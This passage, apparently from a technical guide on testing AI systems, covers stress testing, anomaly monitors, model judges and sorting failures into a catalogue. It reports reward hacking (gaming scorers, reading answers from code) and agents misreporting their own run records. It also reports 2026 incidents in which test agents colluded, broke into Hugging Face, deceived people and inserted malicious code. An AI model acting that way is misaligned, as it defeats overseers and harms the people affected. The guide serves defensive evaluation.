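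Other failures were less useful. Some involved pilots who suddenly accelerated towards another aircraft just before passing it, and Lee and colleagues considered these even rarer than their probability model implied. One reason is that real pilots receive early traffic alerts, which the simulator left out. "Most likely failure" means most likely in the simulator, so someone who knows the setting has to check the results.

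The same search can compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the search for finding failures that occurred in one but not the other. From 2,700 starting encounters, they found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X failed. With the roles reversed, they found 39 on which only TCAS failed. A developer can use this kind of search before an update to look for failures that the old version avoided.

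The method is still in use. For example, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships. It seems harder to apply to the refund agent. Testers can use logs to measure how often the payment tool times out, but they can't easily assign a probability to the next sentence a customer writes.

### Tests written by models

Language models can write a plausible complaint with a matching order history, whereas a fuzzer is limited to simpler changes such as randomising a timeout. *Agent-Testing Agent* (2025) describes an earlier framework for customer support, ALMITA, in which a model turns a customer's intention into a procedure with tool calls. ALMITA expands this procedure into a branching diagram with added noise and follows different paths through it to simulate conversations. Agent-Testing Agent itself examines how the target agent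 is built to identify possible weaknesses, then writes tests for them and adapts the tests as results come in. *ProbeLLM* (2026) also uses past outcomes to choose each new test, but it tests a language model's answers rather than an agent's actions.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) generated whole working environments. It began with 14 tasks from 10 existing benchmarks, including code editing, spreadsheet work and customer service, and selected tasks that the target agent had failed in a first trial. A model rewrote each task in a new setting. Each generated test had an environment, an instruction, a checker to decide whether the agent had succeeded, and a reference solution.

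Many of the generated tests were defective. The first check required the reference solution to pass and doing nothing to fail, which eliminated 349 candidates over 1,451 rounds of building. A separate reviewing agent then compared the instruction with the checker and rejected another 638, bringing the total rejected to about two-thirds. In 565 rounds the reviewer found a shortcut that earned a pass without the intended work. In 323 the checker did not evaluate the outcome the instruction asked for, and in 255 it enforced a requirement the instruction did not mention. Without the review, a team would have recorded failures for agents that broke unstated rules and passes for agents that had not done the work.

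Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 347 environments and 22 combinations of model and agent software. They tested 119 of their explanations for these failures by generating new tasks that kept the suspected trigger and changed the rest. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a new task might ask it to query a database and save the answer in a different format.

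| Result in the new tasks | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Error recurred in at least two-thirds of three or more tasks | 20 (17%) |
| Error recurred, but in fewer than two-thirds | 26 (22%) |
| Error never recurred | 48 (40%) |
| Too few new tasks to decide | 25 (21%) |

It would therefore be rash to treat one failed run as a general weakness of the agent, or to dismiss the 48 errors that never recurred. The explanation of an error may have named the wrong trigger, or the agent may fail only occasionally. A model judged whether each error had recurred, so some classifications may also be wrong.

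### From failures found to a failure rate

Search programs choose cases that look likely to fail, so the share of searches that find a failure is not the system's failure rate. In the ACAS X work, 18% of searches ended in a near collision after thousands of attempts. For another prototype, the rate in sampled encounters was about 0.017%, roughly a thousandth of that. Adding up the probabilities of the failing runs would not give the failure rate either, because the program doesn't find every run that fails.

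Counts from a search can mislead testers about which system is better. Huang and colleagues found 87 failures with the model Kimi K3, compared with an average of about 57 for each combination of model and software. But when they ran 15 combinations on the same five environments, Kimi K3 had the lowest failure rate, at 22%. They caution that the first counts came from adaptive searches, not matched comparisons. The 22% does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use either, because they chose the five environments to show differences between agents. *CART* (2026), which applies adaptive search to language models, also warns that the share of tests spent on a type of failure does not estimate how common it is in the real world.

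Targeted tests can give a failure rate if the tester knows how often each condition occurs in use. Suppose the warehouse adds a cold store, where fog forms whenever the doors open, and extends the envelope to include it. The team tests the detector on 100 people in fog and 100 in clear air. It misses 20 in fog and 1 in clear air.

The raw failure rate is 21 out of 200, or 10.5%. But fog makes up only 1% of use, so the team should weight each result by its share:

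0.01 × 20/100 + 0.99 × 1/100 = 0.0020 + 0.0099 = 0.0119

The estimated failure rate in use is 1.19%, about a ninth of the raw figure. The raw figure is higher because the team ran half its tests in fog.

Most of the 1.19% comes from clear air, where the estimate rests on a single miss. With two misses the total would be 2.18%, and with none it would be 0.20%. The team should therefore give confidence bounds with its estimate and run any further tests to refine it in clear air, even though fog produces far more failures. The assumed share of fog has a smaller effect, but the estimate still rises to 1.95% if fog makes up 5% of use.

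The calculation also assumes that the 100 fog scenes are typical of fog in the cold store. If an optimiser had picked the worst ones, 20% would overstate the failure rate in fog, and weighting by the share of fog could not correct it. Testers who want to find failures efficiently and still estimate the failure rate can use importance sampling. They draw difficult cases more often than they occur in use, record the probability of drawing each one, and weight each result by its probability in use divided by its probability in the test. Here, each fog result gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each clear one 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, which again gives 1.19%. The method works only if every condition that can cause a failure in use has some chance of appearing in the test. Lee and colleagues note that researchers have used importance sampling to find rare events faster, but that it doesn't exploit the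 way failures build up step by step.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What the tester needs | Main cost | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from expected use | Records or a model of real use | Many runs for rare failures | Estimating a failure rate |
| Designed experiment | Control over a few factors | Repeated runs at each point | Describing average performance |
| Covering array | A list of factors and values | Setting up unusual combinations | Finding failures from small combinations |
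| Fuzzing | Automatic inputs and an automatic oracle | Computing time | Finding crashes and broken rules |
| Optimisation | A measure of closeness to failure | Many runs, usually in simulation | Finding worst cases |
| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator with a probability model | Building and checking the simulator | Finding likely sequences that end in failure |
| Model-written tests | A model and a way to check its tests | Reviewing defective tests | Finding failures in open-ended tasks |

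The choice of search method often depends on how much access testers have to the model. The Department of Defense guidebook describes purchases in which the government cannot query the model separately from the rest of the system or examine its parameters. Testers then have to provoke failures through the whole system, and the guidebook describes simulation as particularly important for this. It also warns that the available tools for automated adversarial search assume that a simulator already exists and has been approved for the purpose. Without one, a team with a real vehicle and two days to test it in an aisle would do better with a covering array.

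The cost of a search varies widely between systems. When Huang and colleagues replayed fixed tasks, the average run used between 112,000 and 3.49 million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), depending on the model and software. A search of 2,000 runs could therefore cost far more for one agent than for another. For the detector, each run on a stored picture costs almost nothing, and most of the money goes on staging and labelling new scenes.

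If the shop wants to estimate how many refunds its agent will get wrong next month, it should spend most of its testing budget on a random sample of requests. If it worries about a rare but costly error, such as a double payment, it can fuzz the payment tool with timeouts and have a model write difficult customer conversations. It should keep the two sets of results separate, because adding failures from the search to the random sample would inflate the estimated error rate.

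## Detecting anomalous behaviour in outputs and run records

A round of tests produces far more material than people can read, such as 10,000 run records when the shop replays 10,000 refund requests. Comparing end states with labels shows whether the right sum reached the right customer, but it doesn't reveal that the agent looked up the same order six times. Testers therefore use monitors, which here means programs that pick out inputs, outputs or run records for a person to examine. Figures for the running examples remain illustrative.

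### Unfamiliar inputs

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) defines out-of-distribution detection as a model's ability to identify inputs that deviate significantly from its training data. In practice, a monitor uses a formula to score each input and flags those whose scores pass a threshold.

For the camera component, the score could be based on features, the few hundred numbers that the image detector computes to summarise a picture while turning pixels into boxes. The team stores the features of the training pictures, and the monitor measures the distance from each new picture's features to the nearest stored ones. To set the threshold, the team runs the monitor on 1,000 ordinary pictures not used in training and picks the distance that 950 of them fall below. A foggy picture from the cold store will probably exceed the threshold, but so will about 5% of ordinary pictures.

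Other scores need no stored pictures. If a model classifies pictures, the monitor can use the highest probability the model gives to any class and treat a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar picture. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) lists this among the methods that reuse signals from a trained model. Other methods change the training, for example by adding examples of unfamiliar inputs.

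Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that scores based on uncertainty or features don't measure whether an input is unfamiliar. A model may be uncertain about a half-hidden person in an aisle it has seen thousands of times. A detector that has never seen a mannequin may give it features close to a person's, because its training never required it to separate the two. They find that larger models and more data don't remove this problem.

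Even with a perfect measure of how unfamiliar an input is, testers could not tell whether the output is wrong. If a detector makes mistakes on 10 of 50 unfamiliar pictures and 38 of 950 familiar ones, a perfect out-of-distribution monitor flags all 50 unfamiliar pictures but finds only 10 of the 48 mistakes. The detector handled the other 40 flagged pictures correctly.

*SAM3-O2D2* (2026) uses a second image model, SAM3, to confirm each object that a detector reports, and treats unconfirmed objects as unfamiliar. It wrongly rejected 5.00% of the familiar cases. Of those 5.00 percentage points, 4.73 came from mistakes by the detector, such as a wrong class or a box where there was no object, and only 0.27 came from real objects that SAM3 failed to confirm. These rejections count as errors in a benchmark of unfamiliarity, but a tester looking for failures would want to see most of them because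 they reveal the detector's mistakes.

Input monitors are still useful for other purposes. They can show that the system is receiving pictures from outside its operating envelope, or help a team choose which new pictures to label first. They can also trigger a switch to a safer mode while the vehicle is running, which is part of resilience. To judge whether a monitor finds failures, testers should mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs in one test set and count how many of the system's mistakes the monitor catches. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* describes this joint evaluation as more realistic than the usual practice of treating the two groups separately.

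### Confidence, disagreement and repeats

The detector returned an empty list for the kneeling worker, and an empty list has no confidence score. The team can use confidence here only if it also logs the boxes that score below the cut-off. It could then review every picture with a dropped box that scored between 0.25 and 0.5. The review would find the kneeling worker, whose box scored 0.31, and probably some coats on hooks, but it would miss a person whose box scored 0.02.

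Disagreement between models can reveal some of these confident mistakes, as long as the models don't share them. The comparison has to cover the whole image, because a method that only confirms boxes the detector has drawn, such as SAM3-O2D2, can't find people the detector missed.

Testers can send the refund agent the same request several times. If 17 of 20 runs end in a refund and 3 in a referral, at least one of those outcomes is probably wrong. Pan and colleagues likewise expect a reliable system not to contradict itself across repeated runs when it presents its answer as certain.

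Testers can also compare numbers across runs, such as how many tool calls each one made. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) flag unusual values by their z-score, the number of standard deviations from the group's mean. Their usual threshold is 2. When they compare whole runs, they calculate the mean and standard deviation without the run they are checking.

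An extreme value inflates the standard deviation it is measured against when its own run is included in the group. Suppose the agent looked up the order once in six runs, twice in three runs and six times in the tenth run. With all ten runs in the group, the mean is 1.8, the standard deviation is 1.55 and the tenth run has a z-score of 2.7. Compared with only the other nine runs, whose mean is 1.33 and standard deviation 0.5, its z-score is 9.3. In a group of ten that includes the run being measured, no z-score can exceed 2.85, so a threshold of 3 would never raise an alert.

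Consistent behaviour can still be wrong. Boston and colleagues tested an early-stage system for auditing documents and found the same gap between its processing stages in every run. A monitor that checked only for variation would have missed it. They found it with a separate check of how the stages fitted together.

### Rules and unusual sequences

Some simple checks on run records don't need a model. The shop can write rules that flag a second payment on one order, a payment with no earlier look-up, or access to someone else's order. It can also count how often each tool call follows another in ordinary runs, and flag any run with a very rare pair.

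Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend starting with summary statistics and searches for standard error messages. Their guide, written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), METR and other organisations, lists several patterns worth a closer look:

- an agent that keeps calling the same failed tool
- a run that stops close to its limit on steps or tokens
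- a successful run with suspiciously few steps, which may have used an unintended shortcut
- a model that solves hard tasks but fails easier ones

Word searches are less dependable. In the guide's worked example, agents scored unexpectedly low on cybersecurity tasks. Dubois and colleagues read some of the records and found that agents had sometimes refused to carry out key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". They then searched all the records for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few cases, but different models refused in different words, and some clear refusals contained none of the three search terms. Dubois and colleagues then used a model judge.

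### Judges that read the whole record

NIST warns that manual spot checks may miss rare behaviour such as cheating. A model judge can review every record, but testers need to specify what it should look for and how it should report what it finds.

Dubois and colleagues advise defining each category with examples and having the judge explain its reasoning before it gives a label. The judge should also cite the lines it relies on, because judges sometimes report content that isn't in the record. The judge's instructions have to make clear where the record begins and ends, since some judges started doing the agent's task instead of grading the agent's work.

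They also suggest an "other" category, which can reveal behaviour nobody anticipated. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for following long agent runs, warns that forcing a choice among unsuitable categories can produce labels that are consistent but incorrect. Running the judge again would not expose this error. Labels also depend on what the judge reads. When one agent delegates work to another, *Transect*'s default setting labels that work from the instructions alone. If the second agent was told to survey literature but spent the run debugging, the label still describes a literature survey. The default is therefore poorly suited to finding agents that depart from their instructions.

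Judges tend to perform poorly on very long records, so Dubois and colleagues suggest splitting them. Splitting works for a tool timeout, which is visible in one entry, but a judge that sees only part of a record can miss a second payment made 200 steps after the first. Context from outside the record also matters, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends giving all the instructions the agent received to a judge that has to decide whether the agent cheated.

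### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 20 of the shop's 10,000 runs are truly anomalous. A monitor flags 90% of anomalous runs and 2% of ordinary ones:

- true alerts: 0.90 × 20 = 18
- false alerts: 0.02 × 9,980 ≈ 200

Only 18 of the 218 alerts, or about 8%, point to real anomalies. When anomalies are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alerts than true ones, because it applies to so many ordinary runs. This is known as the base-rate problem.

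The monitor still saves reviewers a lot of work. They would find one anomaly in every 500 runs picked at random, but one in every 12 alerts. At ten minutes a run, reading the alerts takes about 36 hours, while reading all the records would take almost 1,700. However, reviewers have to confirm alerts before counting them as anomalies or grouping them into failure modes.

Detecting more of the anomalies would hardly change the share of alerts that are real, which is 8%. With perfect detection, 20 of 220 alerts would be real, or 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise the share to 47%, with 18 real alerts and about 20 false ones.

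Researchers often rate out-of-distribution scores by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, so it can be high even when nearly every alert is false. *Epistemic Deep Learning* describes another measure, AUPRC, as particularly informative when such inputs are rare. AUPRC takes into account the share of alerts that are correct.

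Published error rates for model judges are often much higher than those in the example. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built judges to find four kinds of flaw in tests of agents. They compared the judges' labels with those of human reviewers, who examined 742 records.

| Flaw in the test | GPT-5.4: flaws found | GPT-5.4: false alarms | Claude Sonnet 4.6: flaws found | Claude Sonnet 4.6: false alarms |
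|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could reach the answer | 70% | 16% | 42% | 5% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 3% | 45% | 11% |
| Agent could guess the answer | 93% | 14% | 44% | 6% |
| Broken tool | 74% | 11% | 17% | 8% |

If these rates applied to the shop's 10,000 runs, between 0.4% and 1.7% of alerts would be real. Flaws are far more common in some test sets, where a larger share of the same judges' alerts would be real. For example, if one run in eight had the flaw, a judge that catches 70% of flawed runs and wrongly flags 16% of the others would be right in about 38% of its alerts.

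The trade-off between missed flaws and false alarms depends on how two judges' verdicts are combined. For answers that the agent could reach, flagging a record when either judge objected found 75% of flaws with 20% false alarms. A stricter rule that gave more weight to agreement found 39% with 4% false alarms. Some false alarms came from missing context. For example, one benchmark deliberately leaves the agent to install software packages, and judges without this information reported the missing packages as a fault.

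### Measuring what a monitor misses

Reviewing alerts reveals the false ones but not the anomalies that raised no alert. Testers can estimate how many anomalies the monitor misses by seeding the records with known ones. The shop's testers could edit 50 run records to add a second payment to each, then mix them in with the rest. If the monitor flags 45, its detection rate is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. This rate applies to double payments like those the testers wrote, and the monitor may do worse on real anomalies that look different.

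Mohl and colleagues planted flaws to help develop their judges because natural records contained few clear ones. They left the planted flaws out of the final error rates. Boston and colleagues planted errors in synthetic audit documents and found that their monitors could not distinguish these documents from clean ones. They attribute this to defects in the audit system that masked the planted errors. So when a monitor misses planted errors, testers should also consider whether the system was working well enough for an error to stand out.

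Another way to estimate the detection rate is to audit a random sample of the runs that the monitor did not flag. In the base-rate example, 9,782 runs raised no alert, and 2 of them are anomalous. An auditor who reads 500 of these runs has about a 90% chance of finding neither. The auditor could then conclude, with 95% confidence, only that at most about 0.6% of the unflagged runs are anomalous. That allows for up to 58 missed anomalies, so the detection rate could be as low as 24%. If the auditor did find one, it would represent about 20 anomalies among all the unflagged runs, and the estimated detection rate would be 48%, although the true rate is 90%.

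Mohl and colleagues aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records for each benchmark, then used this kind of weighting. They estimate that about 100 confirmed cases are needed to measure a detection rate usefully. If 10% of records contain the flaw, reviewers must read about 1,000 records to find that many. At the shop's rate of 0.2%, they would need to read about 50,000.

Ruling out a common problem takes far fewer records. Suppose 5% of records are bad and a human reviewer notices 80% of those. The reviewer then has a 4% chance of finding a bad record in each reading, and a 0.96⁷⁵ ≈ 5% chance of finding none in 75 readings. Mohl and colleagues therefore consider it enough for people to read about 75 records and find no violations to conclude that fewer than 5% of records are bad. A judge that notices only half of the bad records would need to read about 120.

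To validate a model judge, testers compare its labels with human labels on records they did not use to write the judge's instructions. Simple agreement is a poor measure, because a judge that never flags anything would agree with a perfect human reviewer on 99.8% of the shop's runs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

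*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 between people and a judge that had notes listing the subgoals of each task. Checking a list of subgoals is easier than finding unexpected behaviour, and the calculation counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which raises the figure. Mohl and colleagues' results may also be inflated, since their human reviewers could see the judges' output when labelling the final test set. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding it. People also overlook things in long records, so human labels aren't a perfect standard.

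Validation results apply only to the judge and instructions that were tested. In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), researchers tried three models as the judge. They discarded one because it often failed to produce validly formatted output, and only the third classified records satisfactorily. Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the whole setup whenever the model changes.

### Reward hacking

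In reward hacking, a system satisfies its scorer without doing the intended task. Suppose the refund agent's automatic scorer checks only that an order's status is "refunded", and the agent has a tool that can edit the status. The agent can then get full marks by editing the status without paying the customer. In a well-known earlier case, a program playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course.

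Reviewers can often detect a successful hack from the run record, but not from the score. In one benchmark that Mohl and colleagues examined, the agent had to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting plot. It read the labels in the plotting program's code instead and never ran the full sequence. The answer was correct, but the run did not show that the agent could reproduce the research. When NIST searched its own older run records with a model-based tool, it found agents gaming graders and using leaked solutions. Staff confirmed each case of successful cheating that NIST reported.

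Such behaviour is common when shortcuts are easy to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks and tested seven agents. Two model judges classified 21% to 76% of each agent's runs as reward hacking. When the instructions included a rule about valid solutions, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62% to 38%, but the other agents' rates changed little relative to their margins of error. GPT-5.4 was also one of the judges, and Dubois and colleagues warn that judges sometimes favour their own outputs.

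A judge may also lack the evidence it needs. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task description, the run record and the outcome for a small sample of runs. The model missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly accused 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than chance. For the final labels, researchers also used the grader's code, records of how the outcome reached the score, and the configuration of the test environment. In the refund example, a judge can't tell why the agent's edit matters unless it knows that the scorer reads only the status field.

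Comparing runs can give a judge some context for detecting reward hacks. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) gives the judge a cluster of runs, drawn from a set of 517, and has it identify those that contain hacks. For programming tasks, testers can also hide some test cases from the agent. In *EvilGenie* (2025), no outright hack passed all the test cases on clearly specified problems, excluding solutions that relied on heuristics. But honest programs that contain bugs can also fail hidden tests, and some agents hacked without passing even the visible tests, so testers who review only successful runs would miss them.

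### Incidents during tests in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research studied about 1,300 run records and over 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. A reviewer who read one run at a time could easily have missed the scale of the coordination.

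The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The investigators' data also left out a small part of the activity. In about 7% of the records, agents had made some entries misrepresent what they did, although METR saw this only on a small scale. Testers therefore need some evidence that the agent cannot alter, such as the payment provider's ledger for the refund agent.

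The records also exposed a problem with the evaluation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

People noticed early signs well before the attack on Hugging Face. An internal OpenAI team observed message-board activity and disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also flagged activity on 27 June, yet the run continued. OpenAI dates the compromise to 11–13 July. It detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected this to Hugging Face the next day.

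OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is weak evidence of how well they would detect a new kind of behaviour, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Better detection also would not have been enough to prevent the breach if staff had again let a flagged run continue.

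Later that month, AISI found unsanctioned behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, in which AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, directed at real people and organisations. These included attempts to deceive people and to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

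Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine out of 43 is 21%, but this is not a reliable failure rate for Mythos 5 because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left behind.

The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading, and found that some agents had received faulty instructions, which led them to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended scope. Other agents acted the same way with correct instructions. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation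 as it ran. It is now adding one and auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

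## Sorting anomalies into a catalogue of failure modes

Once reviewers have confirmed the alerts, the team has a list of odd runs and missed people, each described in somebody's own words. If the team fixes these cases one at a time, it may fix the same problem five times because each description is different. Testers therefore sort the cases into a catalogue with one entry per failure mode. The figures for the running examples are again illustrative.

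Few teams can investigate every anomaly in depth. When Boston and colleagues tested an auditing system, they used fixed rules to route findings by severity. They sent 243 of the 10,453 findings from 220 runs to people and left the rest to automatic tracking. This cut the number of findings people had to read by a factor of 43, but it relies on the severity labels. A serious failure that a monitor had labelled "marginal" would reach a person only if it turned up in the periodic samples that the scheme also requires.

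### Reproducing the anomaly

Suppose the shop's database shows two payments of $40 on order 1182. The tester restores the database to its state before the run, sends the same customer messages and makes the payment tool time out at the same moment. The agent pays twice in 6 of 20 reruns, so the anomaly is repeatable, at a rate of roughly 30%.

A single clean rerun is weak evidence against a failure mode, because a failure that occurs in 30% of runs will not appear in one rerun 70% of the time. Ten reruns would all miss it about 3% of the time. For a failure that occurs in 5% of runs, the tester needs 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. If an anomaly doesn't recur, the team should keep the run record and mark the case as unreproduced, since it may be a rare failure.

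Rerunning the detector once on the stored picture is usually enough. If the boxes change, the tester should check whether the detector version or the way the software prepares the picture has changed.

### When the test is at fault

A failure can recur on every run because the test is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a problem, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and removing the faulty ones.

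OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed in some detail. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix failed if it had no function of that name. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One of these descriptions covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three. The other 7 problems had miscellaneous faults.

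OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall rate would be 16.4%. Even then, a model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure progress.

Models can also pass a faulty test for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. An audit that starts from failures is poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions, so testers should also examine some passes.

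OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

τ-bench (tau-bench), which simulates customer service, is closer to the refund agent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite an earlier audit that found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. When they dropped those tasks, measured accuracy rose for all the agents. Calibration, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, also improved. An agent that solves a task and says it is 90% sure looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

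Faulty tests cause a larger share of failures as a system improves. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tests reject every correct answer. If an early version of the refund agent fails 400 tests, the faulty ones account for 12.5% of its failures, but if a later version fails only 80, they account for 62.5%. A team that trusts those tests would then spend most of its time on problems that don't exist.

For order 1182, the tester checks the payment provider's ledger to confirm that the payment was made twice, since the test database might have recorded one payment in two rows. The tester also checks that the requirement says "once". If the test is wrong, the team has to correct it and rerun it on every version being compared.

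### Reducing the case and finding the decisive step

The original conversation had 14 messages, two orders, a complaint about the courier and a tool timeout. To find out which of these are needed to make the agent pay twice, the tester deletes half the messages and runs the case again. If the agent still pays twice, the deleted half wasn't needed. If it doesn't, the tester restores that half and deletes something else. Each version needs about ten runs because the failure is intermittent.

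The tester ends up with one order, one sentence asking for a refund, and a payment tool that pays and then times out. In a final variation, the tool times out before it pays. The agent tries again, and the customer correctly gets one refund. The failure therefore requires the timeout to come after the payment.

Reduction can introduce a new failure. If a tester pastes the kneeling worker onto a plain floor to see whether the surroundings matter, the detector might miss him because of the pasted edges. The tester can check for this by pasting an upright worker onto the same floor. If the detector misses the upright worker too, the pasted picture provides no evidence about kneeling.

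In a long run, the tester also has to work out where things went wrong. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, look for the critical failure, the first one from which the agent doesn't recover. It may come well after the first mistake. In one run they describe, a coordinating agent recovered from a problem with its web-browsing agent by switching to a file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. An earlier dataset had marked the browsing problem as the failure.

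For order 1182, the run record shows a payment call at step 7, a timeout at step 8, a second payment call at step 9 and a misleading reply at step 10. Step 9 is the decisive step because the agent could still have checked whether the first payment went through after the timeout. The reply at step 10 is also a failure, since it tells the customer about only one refund, but correcting it wouldn't recover the money.

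Barke and colleagues had annotators mark every failure in a run before choosing the critical one, which took 20 to 24 minutes a run on average. They found 295 failures in 44 runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks. They also built a tool that derives rules from the agent's task, tools and policies, checks each step against them and passes any violations to a model judge. The tool found the exact critical step in 83% of runs by an agent system for cloud-service incidents, where the median run had three steps, but in only 36% of the Magentic-One runs. In one case the coordinating agent wrongly treated a PDF as downloaded, and the tool instead picked the much later step where a safety filter blocked the run. Testers can use such a tool to decide where to start reading, but they still need to read the steps before the one it picks.

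Some failures have no single wrong step. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise from interactions between controllers even when every component works as designed. The shop may have designed its payment tool to accept two identical requests because some customers are owed two equal refunds. Retrying a failed call is also usually sensible. The catalogue entry should then describe the combination of the retry and the tool's acceptance of identical requests.

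### Grouping, naming and recording

The tester next compares the reduced case with others. Two cases belong together if the system does the same wrong thing under the same conditions, so that one test could detect both. A shared effect is not enough to group them. For example, another customer might receive two refunds because she wrote from two email addresses and the agent handled each message separately. The database would look the same, but better handling of timeouts wouldn't prevent this duplicate refund.

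A good name for a failure mode describes the behaviour closely enough for someone else to recognise it. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of teams of language-model agents, groups descriptions of failures into 16 themes. One of them, "moved without confirming layout", covers 109 descriptions. A name such as "reasoning error" would be too broad because it fits almost any failure, and "missing timeout instruction" would name a cause that nobody has confirmed.

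The shop's completed entry could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Pays again after a timeout hides a completed payment |
| Status | Confirmed failure, reproduced |
| System under test | Agent release 2.3, with its model version, standing instructions and payment tool version |
| Requirement broken | Refund eligible purchases once and in full |
| Conditions | Payment tool pays, then times out before confirming |
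| Smallest case | One $40 order, one message asking for a refund, one timeout after payment |
| Decisive step | Second payment call without checking whether the first succeeded |
| Reproduction | 9 of 30 runs of the smallest case |
| Cases found | 1 in a random sample of 1,000 requests; 13 in fuzzing |
| Check on the test | Provider's ledger shows both payments; a second tester confirmed the requirement |
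| Effect | Shop loses the price of the order |
| Severity | Minor if the loss is under $50; serious from $50 to $200 |
| Suspected causes | Tool accepts the same request twice; standing instructions don't cover timeouts |
| Similar entry | Refunds one order in two separate conversations |
| Evidence | Run records of all 14 cases, database before and after, script for the smallest case |

The causes are only suspected until the team changes something and repeats the test. If a failure mode has only one case, the tester should mark it as provisional, because many of the errors that Huang and colleagues retested never recurred.

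The shop's catalogue will probably need several entries for wrong payments. Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench for every model they tested.

### Slice discovery for perception models

The detector doesn't produce a sequence of steps that testers can read, so they look for patterns in the pictures it gets wrong. Slice discovery finds groups of inputs, called slices, on which a model makes unusually many errors.

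If the team has recorded posture, light and distance for every picture, it can calculate the miss rate for each combination. This works only for conditions that somebody thought to record. To find others, the team can group the pictures by appearance.

Suppose the team has labelled 2,000 people in its test images, and the detector misses 60 of them, or 3%. A program crops the images to the annotators' boxes, including the boxes around the people the detector missed. A separate vision model computes features for each crop, because the detector's own features may not separate things it wasn't trained to tell apart. A clustering program then groups crops with similar features, and the team calculates the miss rate in each group.

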